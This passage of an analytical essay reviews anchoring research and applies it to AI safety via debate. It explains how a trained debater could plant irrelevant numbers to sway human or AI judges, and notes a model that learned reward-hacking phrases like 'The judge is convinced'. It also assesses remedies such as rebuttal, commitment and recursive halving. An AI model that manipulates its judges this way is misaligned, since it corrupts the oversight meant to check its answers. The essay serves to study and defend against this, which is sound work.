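Bystranowski and colleagues compared studies that presented one anchor with studies that also presented a counter-anchor. The results point in opposite directions:

| Comparison | One anchor | With a counter-anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor against no anchor | 0.63 (47 effects) | 0.40 (8 effects) |
| High anchor against low anchor | 0.84 (25 effects) | 1.18 (10 effects) |

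The fall from 0.63 to 0.40 is only just statistically significant. The rise from 0.84 to 1.18 is not significant, and the true average with a counter-anchor could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.2. Bystranowski and colleagues conclude that counter-anchors work to some extent but do not greatly reduce the effect of the main anchor.

The designs may explain part of the contradiction. If a plaintiff asks for a large sum and the defendant for a small one, the small number should bring awards back towards those of people who saw no number, which lowers d in the top row. In the bottom row, the defendant typically gives the same reply to the high demand and the low one, so the reply lowers awards in both groups and the gap between them can stay the same. In the manslaughter experiment, too, the prosecution's extra 48 months raised the sentence when the defence's demand did not change.

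That would explain why d did not fall, but not why it rose. It may have risen because a reply made people's answers more alike, which raises d. Suppose that without a reply, awards average $200,000 after the high demand and $100,000 after the low one, with a standard deviation of $120,000, so d is 0.83. A counter-anchor might reduce the averages to $140,000 and $80,000 and the standard deviation to $50,000, because everyone has a common low figure in mind. The gap would shrink by $40,000, but d would rise to 1.2. The pooled data don't show whether this happened, and with only ten effects the rise may be noise.

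### Reasons against the number

The most encouraging result comes from people who had to argue against the anchor themselves. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) reports a study of 60 German car mechanics and dealers, whom an experimenter visited at work with a ten-year-old Opel Kadett. All had more than five years' experience, and 51 had more than ten. The experimenter said his girlfriend had dented the car and asked whether it was still worth repairing. He told some of the experts that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks, and told the others 5,000 marks. Another expert had estimated beforehand that a dealer would buy it for 3,300 marks and sell it for 4,500.

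Everyone first said whether the experimenter's figure was too high or too low. Half then gave their own estimate straight away. The experimenter told the other half that a friend of his had called the figure too high (or too low, if it was 2,800), and asked what argued against it. These were the average estimates in marks:

| Experimenter's figure | No reasons asked for | Reasons against the figure |
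|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Anchoring index | 0.47 | 0.16 |

Asking for reasons reduced the gap between the groups by about two thirds, from 1,043 marks to 347. The experts could inspect the car throughout, and the prospect of a repair job gave them a reason to take the question seriously. But each of the four groups had only 15 people, and chance alone would produce a reduction this large about 4 percent of the time, so the true reduction could be much smaller.

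A capable defence lawyer does something similar in court by telling the trial judge that the demand is too high and pointing to facts it leaves out, such as the small value of the stolen goods. The trial judge then has to weigh the number against specific reasons, rather than just hearing that it is unfair or might influence her. The direction of the request also matters, since somebody who hears a low figure has to think of reasons to go higher.

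The friend's remark makes the result harder to interpret. An expert may have lowered the estimate because a second person thought 5,000 marks was too much, rather than because of the reasons the expert then gave. Experts who gave more reasons against the 5,000-mark figure tended to give lower estimates, but the correlation (−0.39) was not statistically significant. There was no reliable link for the 2,800-mark figure, against which experts gave only 1.3 reasons on average.

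A second study by the same researchers did not include such a remark. In it, 31 students estimated the chance that Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and the chance that Oskar Lafontaine would become the opposition's candidate. They first compared each chance with an anchor of 20 or 80 percent, which they were told a device like a wheel of fortune had picked. Some then listed three reasons why the event would happen, some listed three why it would not, and the rest listed none.

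Listing reasons for the event raised the students' estimates, and listing reasons against it lowered them. But the gap between the high and low anchors did not depend significantly on which reasons students listed. Reasons against a high number can therefore offset it, much as a low counter-anchor does, without making people less responsive to numbers. They can also overcorrect, since students who saw 80 percent and argued against the event gave lower estimates than students who saw 20 percent and argued for it. An opponent who always argues for a lower number would likewise make a low anchor's effect worse.

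It may also matter who produces the reasons. In another experiment with Rost, Englich gave participants either the three strongest or the three weakest defence arguments in the shoplifting case, as experienced trial judges had rated them beforehand. Participants could tell the strong arguments from the weak ones, but the prosecutor's number still affected their sentences and the quality of the arguments did not.

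The car experts had to come up with their own reasons, and those reasons had to be about the price. Participants who were given the defence's arguments could accept that an argument was strong without working out how many months it was worth. To get the same benefit, a defence lawyer might do better to ask the trial judge directly for reasons against nine months. It is unknown whether trial judges would answer as usefully as the mechanics did, because the car study tested people familiar with prices from their trade, and the simulations that compared different replies used laypeople.

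## Numbers planted by an AI debater

AI debate has the same safeguard as a trial, because each side hears what the other says and can answer it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to check directly. Two AI systems play a zero-sum game in which each answers the same question and they take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human debate judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information.

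"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a traveller asking where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point the argument has reached, without comparing every destination in the world.

Irving and colleagues' central hypothesis is that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater who wants to win should tell the truth, because an equally capable opponent would expose a lie. Their experiment was small. A program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and got 59.4 percent right when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time if the liar had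 to commit to one wrong digit in advance.

### Why a biased debate judge matters

A trial judge swayed by an irrelevant number gives one defendant the wrong sentence, but a debate judge who makes the same mistake also trains the debaters to use such numbers. This happens because the verdict determines the debaters' reward, and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate in this way, as a method of assigning rewards to a model's answers.

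Random mistakes by judges do limited harm because they average out over thousands of debates, but a bias does not. If mentioning a high figure wins slightly more debates, a model trained on the verdicts will mention high figures more often, even if nobody intended it to. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most debates. If the human verdicts were biased, that model would learn the same bias.

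Models can learn to exploit whoever grades them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where an AI model rather than a person gave the rewards, a model that argued for its answer without an opponent learned to use impersonation and remarks such as "The judge is convinced". The research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already raised the question of whether people could judge a debate accurately if the debaters were better than them at persuasion and deception.

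Planting a number, that is, mentioning a figure for its pull and not as evidence, would be a simple trick of this kind. It would lead debate to reward false answers if four things are true:

1. The verdict depends on a quantity.
2. The planted number moves the debate judge's estimate of that quantity, even if the debate judge is an expert.
3. The opponent's reply does not undo the shift.
4. The shift helps false answers more than true ones.

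### How small a pull can flip a verdict

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether more than 20 percent of its prescriptions contain an error. The true rate is 17 percent, and a debate judge who has read the evidence would estimate the same. Alice argues, correctly, that the rate is below 20 percent. Bob argues that it is above 20 percent, and mentions in passing that rates of 50 percent sometimes occur. He has no source for the figure, and it has nothing to do with this hospital.

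Let the pull be the share of the distance to the planted number that the debate judge's estimate travels:

new estimate = 17 + pull × (50 − 17)

With a pull of one tenth, the estimate becomes 17 + 3.3 = 20.3 percent and Bob wins. The break-even pull, which brings the estimate to exactly 20, is

(20 − 17) ÷ (50 − 17) = 3 ÷ 33 ≈ 0.09

If high and low anchors pull equally hard, the pull equals the anchoring index. An index of 0.09 is far below the 0.41 of the Tucson estate agents and slightly below the 0.11 of the administrative law judges who heard about a television award.

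The example is a convenient one for Bob because the debate judge's own estimate is so close to the threshold. These are the break-even pulls for other cases:

| Debate judge's own estimate | Bob plants 30 percent | Bob plants 50 percent | Bob plants 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 percent | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 10 percent | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 5 percent | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

If the debate judge thinks the rate is 5 percent, Bob's 50 has to influence the judge about as strongly as prosecutors' demands influenced the young German trial judges. A number's influence tends to weaken as the number becomes more extreme, so the last column probably overstates how well absurd numbers work. For example, the auditors who considered a very high rate of management fraud had an anchoring index of only 0.14.

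Debate judges also disagree with one another, so a planted number changes the probability of a wrong verdict. Suppose their estimates follow a bell curve around 17 percent with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Without the planted number, about 35 percent of judges think the rate is above 20 percent and wrongly side with Bob. If the planted number pulls each estimate a tenth of the way toward 50, that share rises to about 52 percent.

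### When a verdict depends on a number

A planted number can only sway a judge who has to estimate a quantity, and many debates don't require that. Whether a proof has a gap or a suspect stole a necklace is a yes-or-no question. Numbers matter when a question has a threshold, like the hospital's 20 percent, or when the answer depends on weighing drawbacks against benefits. Even then, the estimate may move without changing the decision, as it did for the doctors in Iowa.

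But the verdict can itself be a number. Irving and colleagues consider having the debate judge award a score between −1 and 1 instead of a win or loss. They reason that a losing debater has little to lose by trying a misleading argument that might work, and that a score would give it more to lose. But a score is an estimate, so a debater could try to anchor it by announcing that its answer deserves 0.9, even in a debate about a proof or a necklace.

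### Debate judges who lack the relevant knowledge

Research on professionals suggests that years in an occupation do little to protect people from anchors, and that knowing the quantity being estimated, or values close to it, helps more. This is a problem for AI debate, which is meant to supervise AI systems on questions the debate judge could not answer alone. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose scientific and technological topics that the public knows little about, such as mirror life, and recruited non-experts.

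Debate still made these people more accurate. They chose between two statements about a topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. It did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller gain of 6.9 percent for claims about COVID-19, about which many people already had firm opinions.

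These results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about planted numbers. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment argued from instructions alone. They were not trained on the debate judges' verdicts, so they had no chance to learn which tricks work.

There seem to be no debate experiments with experts as judges. An epidemiologist judging a debate about infection rates probably has a figure in mind that would protect her from being swayed by Bob's 50. If the question goes beyond what epidemiologists know, she may be no better protected than a trial judge passing sentence.

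### AI models as debate judges

An AI model can judge debates at much lower cost than a human. Whether debate improves the verdicts depends on the model. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, although the drop could be due to chance.

The best evidence on whether numbers sway AI evaluators comes from a simpler task than debate. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight AI models rate 20 fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 5, where 4 or more counted as acceptable. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI model behind chatbots.) Sometimes the model saw only the text and the criteria. At other times it also saw a note that the text was a revision and that an earlier version had received a certain score.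 The researchers drew this score at random from the range between 0 and 3.99. Over 185,000 valid ratings, the note changed the models' behaviour as follows:

| Model | Change in average rating | Change in share of texts accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
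| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The fall in ratings was statistically reliable for every model except the last. None of the eight is among the strongest models of late 2026, but the two with the largest falls were commercial systems, so the effect is not limited to small or crude models.

It is less clear how much of this is anchoring. The models could not have known that the earlier score was random, and an evaluator who learns that a colleague rejected a previous version has some reason to look at the new one more critically. Every earlier score in the test was below the acceptance threshold, so even the highest meant that the text had failed. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test a plainly irrelevant number.

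The size of the earlier score is a better test, because under anchoring a lower score should pull the rating further down. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 had about a 93 percent probability of giving a 5 when it saw no earlier score, but it almost always gave a 4 when it saw one, whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary of a text about relativity, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised its rating by 0.27 points, an anchoring index of 0.27.

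Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on the summary. An instruction to disregard earlier scores reduced the index from 0.27 to about zero, which is better than warnings have achieved with people. The average rating was still almost half a point lower than without the note, so the instruction removed the effect of the particular number but not the general effect of seeing that the text had been reviewed. An instruction to go through the criteria step by step raised the index to 0.51. Both results come from one text and one model.

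Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, avoided the problem of the plausible source by repeating Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment with AI models. The prompt stated the number on which the wheel landed and then asked the original question. Valencia-Clavijo calculated an average answer for each of six small models from the probabilities it assigned to every answer from 0 to 100 percent. Because the models might have encountered the experiment in training, the main analysis used other questions, such as the share of South American or French-speaking countries in the United Nations, and several pairs of anchors, with the two numbers in each pair 55 points apart.

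Most of the shifts were towards the anchor, but their size varied widely between models. Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B were the most sensitive, on a score that combined the shift in answers with the anchor's measured contribution to them. The study is better evidence that anchoring can arise in language models than of how strongly it affects the models that would judge debates now, because the six models include GPT-2, from 2019.

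### Debates about detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested manipulation in actual debates about four detective stories with known solutions, such as the theft of a diamond necklace. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In some debates, one side used anchoring, faulty logic, technical jargon or sheer length to manipulate the judge. Each manipulation supported the true accusation as often as the false one. Four of the 68 debates had no manipulation.

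The 369 participants, recruited online, each read one debate, chose the suspect they thought guilty and earned a small bonus if they were right. They chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9 percent of the time when the first speaker used a manipulation, and 49.7 percent of the time when the second speaker did. Liu and colleagues report half of this gap, 8.6 percentage points (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2), as the average shift towards the side that used a manipulation.

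For anchoring alone, the shift was 9.2 points (interval −2.4 to 20.4), which was not statistically significant. Only 74 people read a debate with that manipulation. The estimates for the other three manipulations were similar, from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was significant by itself.

The anchoring in this study also used facts instead of numbers. According to the instructions in the appendix, the debater picked one incriminating fact from its opening statement, presented it as the starting point of the case, and returned to it in the rebuttal. In the necklace story, a debater could keep bringing up one guest's pointed heels, which leave marks in the carpet. Debaters were not allowed to invent facts, so the ones they emphasized came from the story and were often relevant. This is closer to a doctor settling too early on one diagnosis than to Bob's 50 percent.

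Liu and colleagues showed each manipulated debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed in the other direction. Otherwise they generated a new version. Because of this selection, the 8.6-point effect is probably larger than an average attempt would produce. But training would also select the attempts that work, so the figure may still be a reasonable guide to what a trained debater could achieve.

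#### Speaking order

Participants were more accurate when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63 percent) than when it spoke second (41 percent). The gap was wider in the debates without manipulation (75 against 32 percent). Participants also sided with the manipulated side more often when it spoke first (67 percent) than when it spoke second (50 percent).

Each story had a fixed order, however. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two, so the accuracy figures compare different stories as well as different orders. Votes from the website that published the stories help to separate the two. The website's readers saw the full text and marked suspects as guilty or innocent. The table gives the culprit's share of the guilty votes that went to the two suspects in the debate, and the accuracy of those participants in the study who explained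 their verdict:

| Story | Culprit's accuser spoke | Culprit's share of website votes | Correct verdicts after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missing quarterback | First | 84% | 72% |
| The diamond necklace | First | 53% | 66% |
| The leprechaun's trophy | Second | 86% | 51% |
| The missing briefcase | Second | 58% | 29% |

Website readers found the culprit about as often in the last two stories as in the first two, so the last two were not harder in themselves. This makes it more likely that speaking first was a real advantage, although with only four stories, the debaters may have presented some cases better than others. The German law students who read both sides' demands in the manslaughter case showed no such order effect.

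Irving and colleagues foresaw the problem and proposed easy remedies. The debaters can make their statements simultaneously, or debate twice, reversing the order the second time. Carro and colleagues used simultaneous statements.

#### Noticing the manipulation

After giving their verdict, participants said whether they had noticed biased arguments, and they were poor at detecting them. Of those who read a manipulated debate, 55 percent reported bias, but so did 49 percent of those who read an unmanipulated one. Only 88 of the 297 people who read a manipulated debate correctly named the manipulated side. Those 88 had sided with it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the rest.

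This may mean that people who spot a trick discount it. But the question came after the verdict, and someone who has just rejected a side is more likely to call it biased. People who noticed the manipulation were also about as accurate about the culprit as those who didn't (52 against 51 percent).

Experience did not protect the participants either. They were not recruited as experts, but they reported how often they had judged or taken part in debates, how well they knew detective puzzles, and how familiar they were with the manipulation they had seen, and none of these helped. The people most familiar with detective stories were correct 42 percent of the time, and the least familiar 58 percent. This is weak evidence about expertise, because reading mysteries is a hobby and does not teach anyone the facts of a particular case.

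### Exposing a baseless number

Liu and colleagues' experiment left out the main safeguard of debate, the opponent's chance to rebut. When they added a manipulation to one side, they left the other side's statements unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out the jargon or the faulty logic. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of a manipulation that goes unanswered.

A real opponent, Alice, could ask where Bob's 50 percent comes from, and he has no source. Among jurors, identifying an anchor barely reduced its effect, and counter-anchors have had mixed results. But those jurors still had to name a sum of money, so the anchor could still affect the amount. In a debate, Bob can lose directly because Alice exposed the number. Irving and colleagues propose instructing debate judges to punish misleading statements once the opponent has revealed them, even if that leaves the original question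 unanswered. They also want a single exposed flaw to be enough to lose, however many good points the debater has made.

Under this rule Alice can win by showing that Bob used a number he could not support, even if the debate judge's estimate does not return to 17 percent. If she usually succeeds, planting numbers will usually lose Bob the debate, and training will discourage it.

The rule works only if people follow it. Irving and colleagues worry that when a debater makes one emotionally convincing point and one weak point, the judge may still believe the emotional one after the opponent refutes the weak one. A planted number is also easy to disguise. If Bob cites a genuine study that found a rate of 50 percent in a different country, Alice has to dispute its relevance, which is much harder to settle than its existence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they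 are in each piece of weak evidence, so that an opponent can attack overconfidence.

They describe a procedure for totals and averages that spares the judge from estimating anything. Their example is counting prime numbers, but the procedure also works for the hospital. Suppose 174 of the hospital's 1,024 prescriptions contain an error, and Bob claims that 512 do. Alice asks him how many there are in each half of the pile. His two answers must add up to 512, so at least one is too high, and Alice says which. Bob then has to divide that half in the same way. After ten rounds, one prescription is left, which Bob says contains an error and Alice says does not. The debate judge checks it, and Bob loses.

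The debate judge has only added small numbers and read one prescription, and never had to guess the rate, so there was no estimate for an anchor to distort. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) studies the more general idea of recursive debate, in which the debaters break a hard problem into simpler ones. The halving procedure works only if somebody can check the records and the debaters have counted them all. It can't settle what a patient's pain is worth or how likely a war is, and people have the least to go on besides the anchor when they estimate quantities like these.

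There is some evidence that a longer exchange can partly make up for a weak debate judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports an experiment with a deliberately weakened AI judge. With one extra rebuttal turn, the trained model came close to the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The tasks did not involve planted numbers.

### Choices instead of estimates

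A debate judge already makes a choice rather than giving a number, which should help, since anchors have moved people's estimates more than their choices. But making a choice can require an estimate. To decide whether more than 20 percent of prescriptions contain an error, the judge has to estimate the error rate, which is why Bob's number influences the answer.

It would be better for the debate judge to choose between two definite figures. If Alice commits to 17 percent and Bob to 50, the judge will choose whichever is closer to the rate the evidence suggests. Bob then wins only if the judge's estimate passes the midpoint, 33.5 percent, which takes a pull of 0.5 instead of 0.09. Commitment also mattered in the experiment with handwritten digits, where the honest debater's share of wins fell from 88.9 to 74.4 percent when the liar did not have to settle on one wrong digit.

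Bob can get around this by committing to 21 percent and still mentioning the 50 in passing. The midpoint is now 19, so a pull of 2 ÷ 33, or about 0.06, is enough. Commitment protects the debate judge only if it covers every number a debater mentions, so that Alice can demand support for the 50 as well as the 21.

Suggestion can also affect choices between categories. Kapetanovic and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 sort marketing messages into three categories according to whether they broke the rules. When the prompt presented a wrong label as the result of an earlier evaluation, accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. Of the 167 messages that the model classified correctly without the label, it switched 17 to the wrong category given in the prompt. A warning to disregard the earlier result reduced this to 7 of 163.

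Irving and colleagues also suggest letting several debate judges vote. Carro and colleagues found that voting weighted by confidence gave the most accurate human verdicts, 65.3 percent compared with 45.8 percent before the debate. But voting corrects random errors much better than errors that all the judges share. In the hospital example, the planted 50 raised the chance that one debate judge sides with Bob from 35 to 52 percent. The chance that a majority of a panel of seven does so rises from about 21 to about 54 percent, so the panel is safer than a single judge without a planted number and slightly worse with one.

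### Whether false answers gain more

A planted number helps the debater who plants it, whether that debater is right or wrong. If the true rate were 23 percent and the debate judge would have estimated 17, the same baseless 50 would produce the correct verdict. Liu and colleagues' results illustrate this. Their figures imply that about 60 percent of participants found the culprit when manipulation favored the true accusation, and about 43 percent when it favored the false one. Since each happened equally often, average accuracy was 51.5 percent with manipulation, almost the same as the 51.4 percent without it.

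Both figures are close to chance, so these debates did not lead people to the truth even when nobody manipulated them. This may be partly because the researchers chose the most suspicious innocent person in each story as the alternative to the culprit.

In training, both debaters would learn to plant numbers if it helped them win, and their numbers would partly cancel out. Alice could answer Bob's 50 by mentioning a hospital with no errors. If each number pulls the estimate a tenth of the way, the result is 17 + 3.3 − 1.7 = 18.6 percent, and Alice wins. But Alice can't go below zero. If Bob raises his number to 90, it adds 7.3 points, the estimate rises to 22.6 percent, and he wins. This favors the answer with more room on its side of the scale, which for a small percentage or a sum of money is usually the higher one, whether or not it is true.

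Carro and colleagues found one sign that false answers may have an advantage of their own. In some experiments, several debate judges discussed the case before deciding. In panels of similar judges, minorities with the right answer gave up their answer more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected theirs, even though the judges who were right had been more confident. In diverse panels the pattern was reversed. This finding concerns how judges influence one another, not how debaters influence judges, but it is a reason not to assume that truth is more persuasive.

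A more serious asymmetry arises if only one debater plants a number. A debater with a true answer can usually win with evidence, so the one with a false answer has more reason to try it. Developers may also train their models not to make baseless statements, which would put the models that comply at a disadvantage against those that don't. If the manipulations in the detective stories are a guide, the debate judge would find the truth in such one-sided debates about 43 percent of the time. The judge therefore needs to enforce any honesty rule by ruling against a debater caught planting a number.
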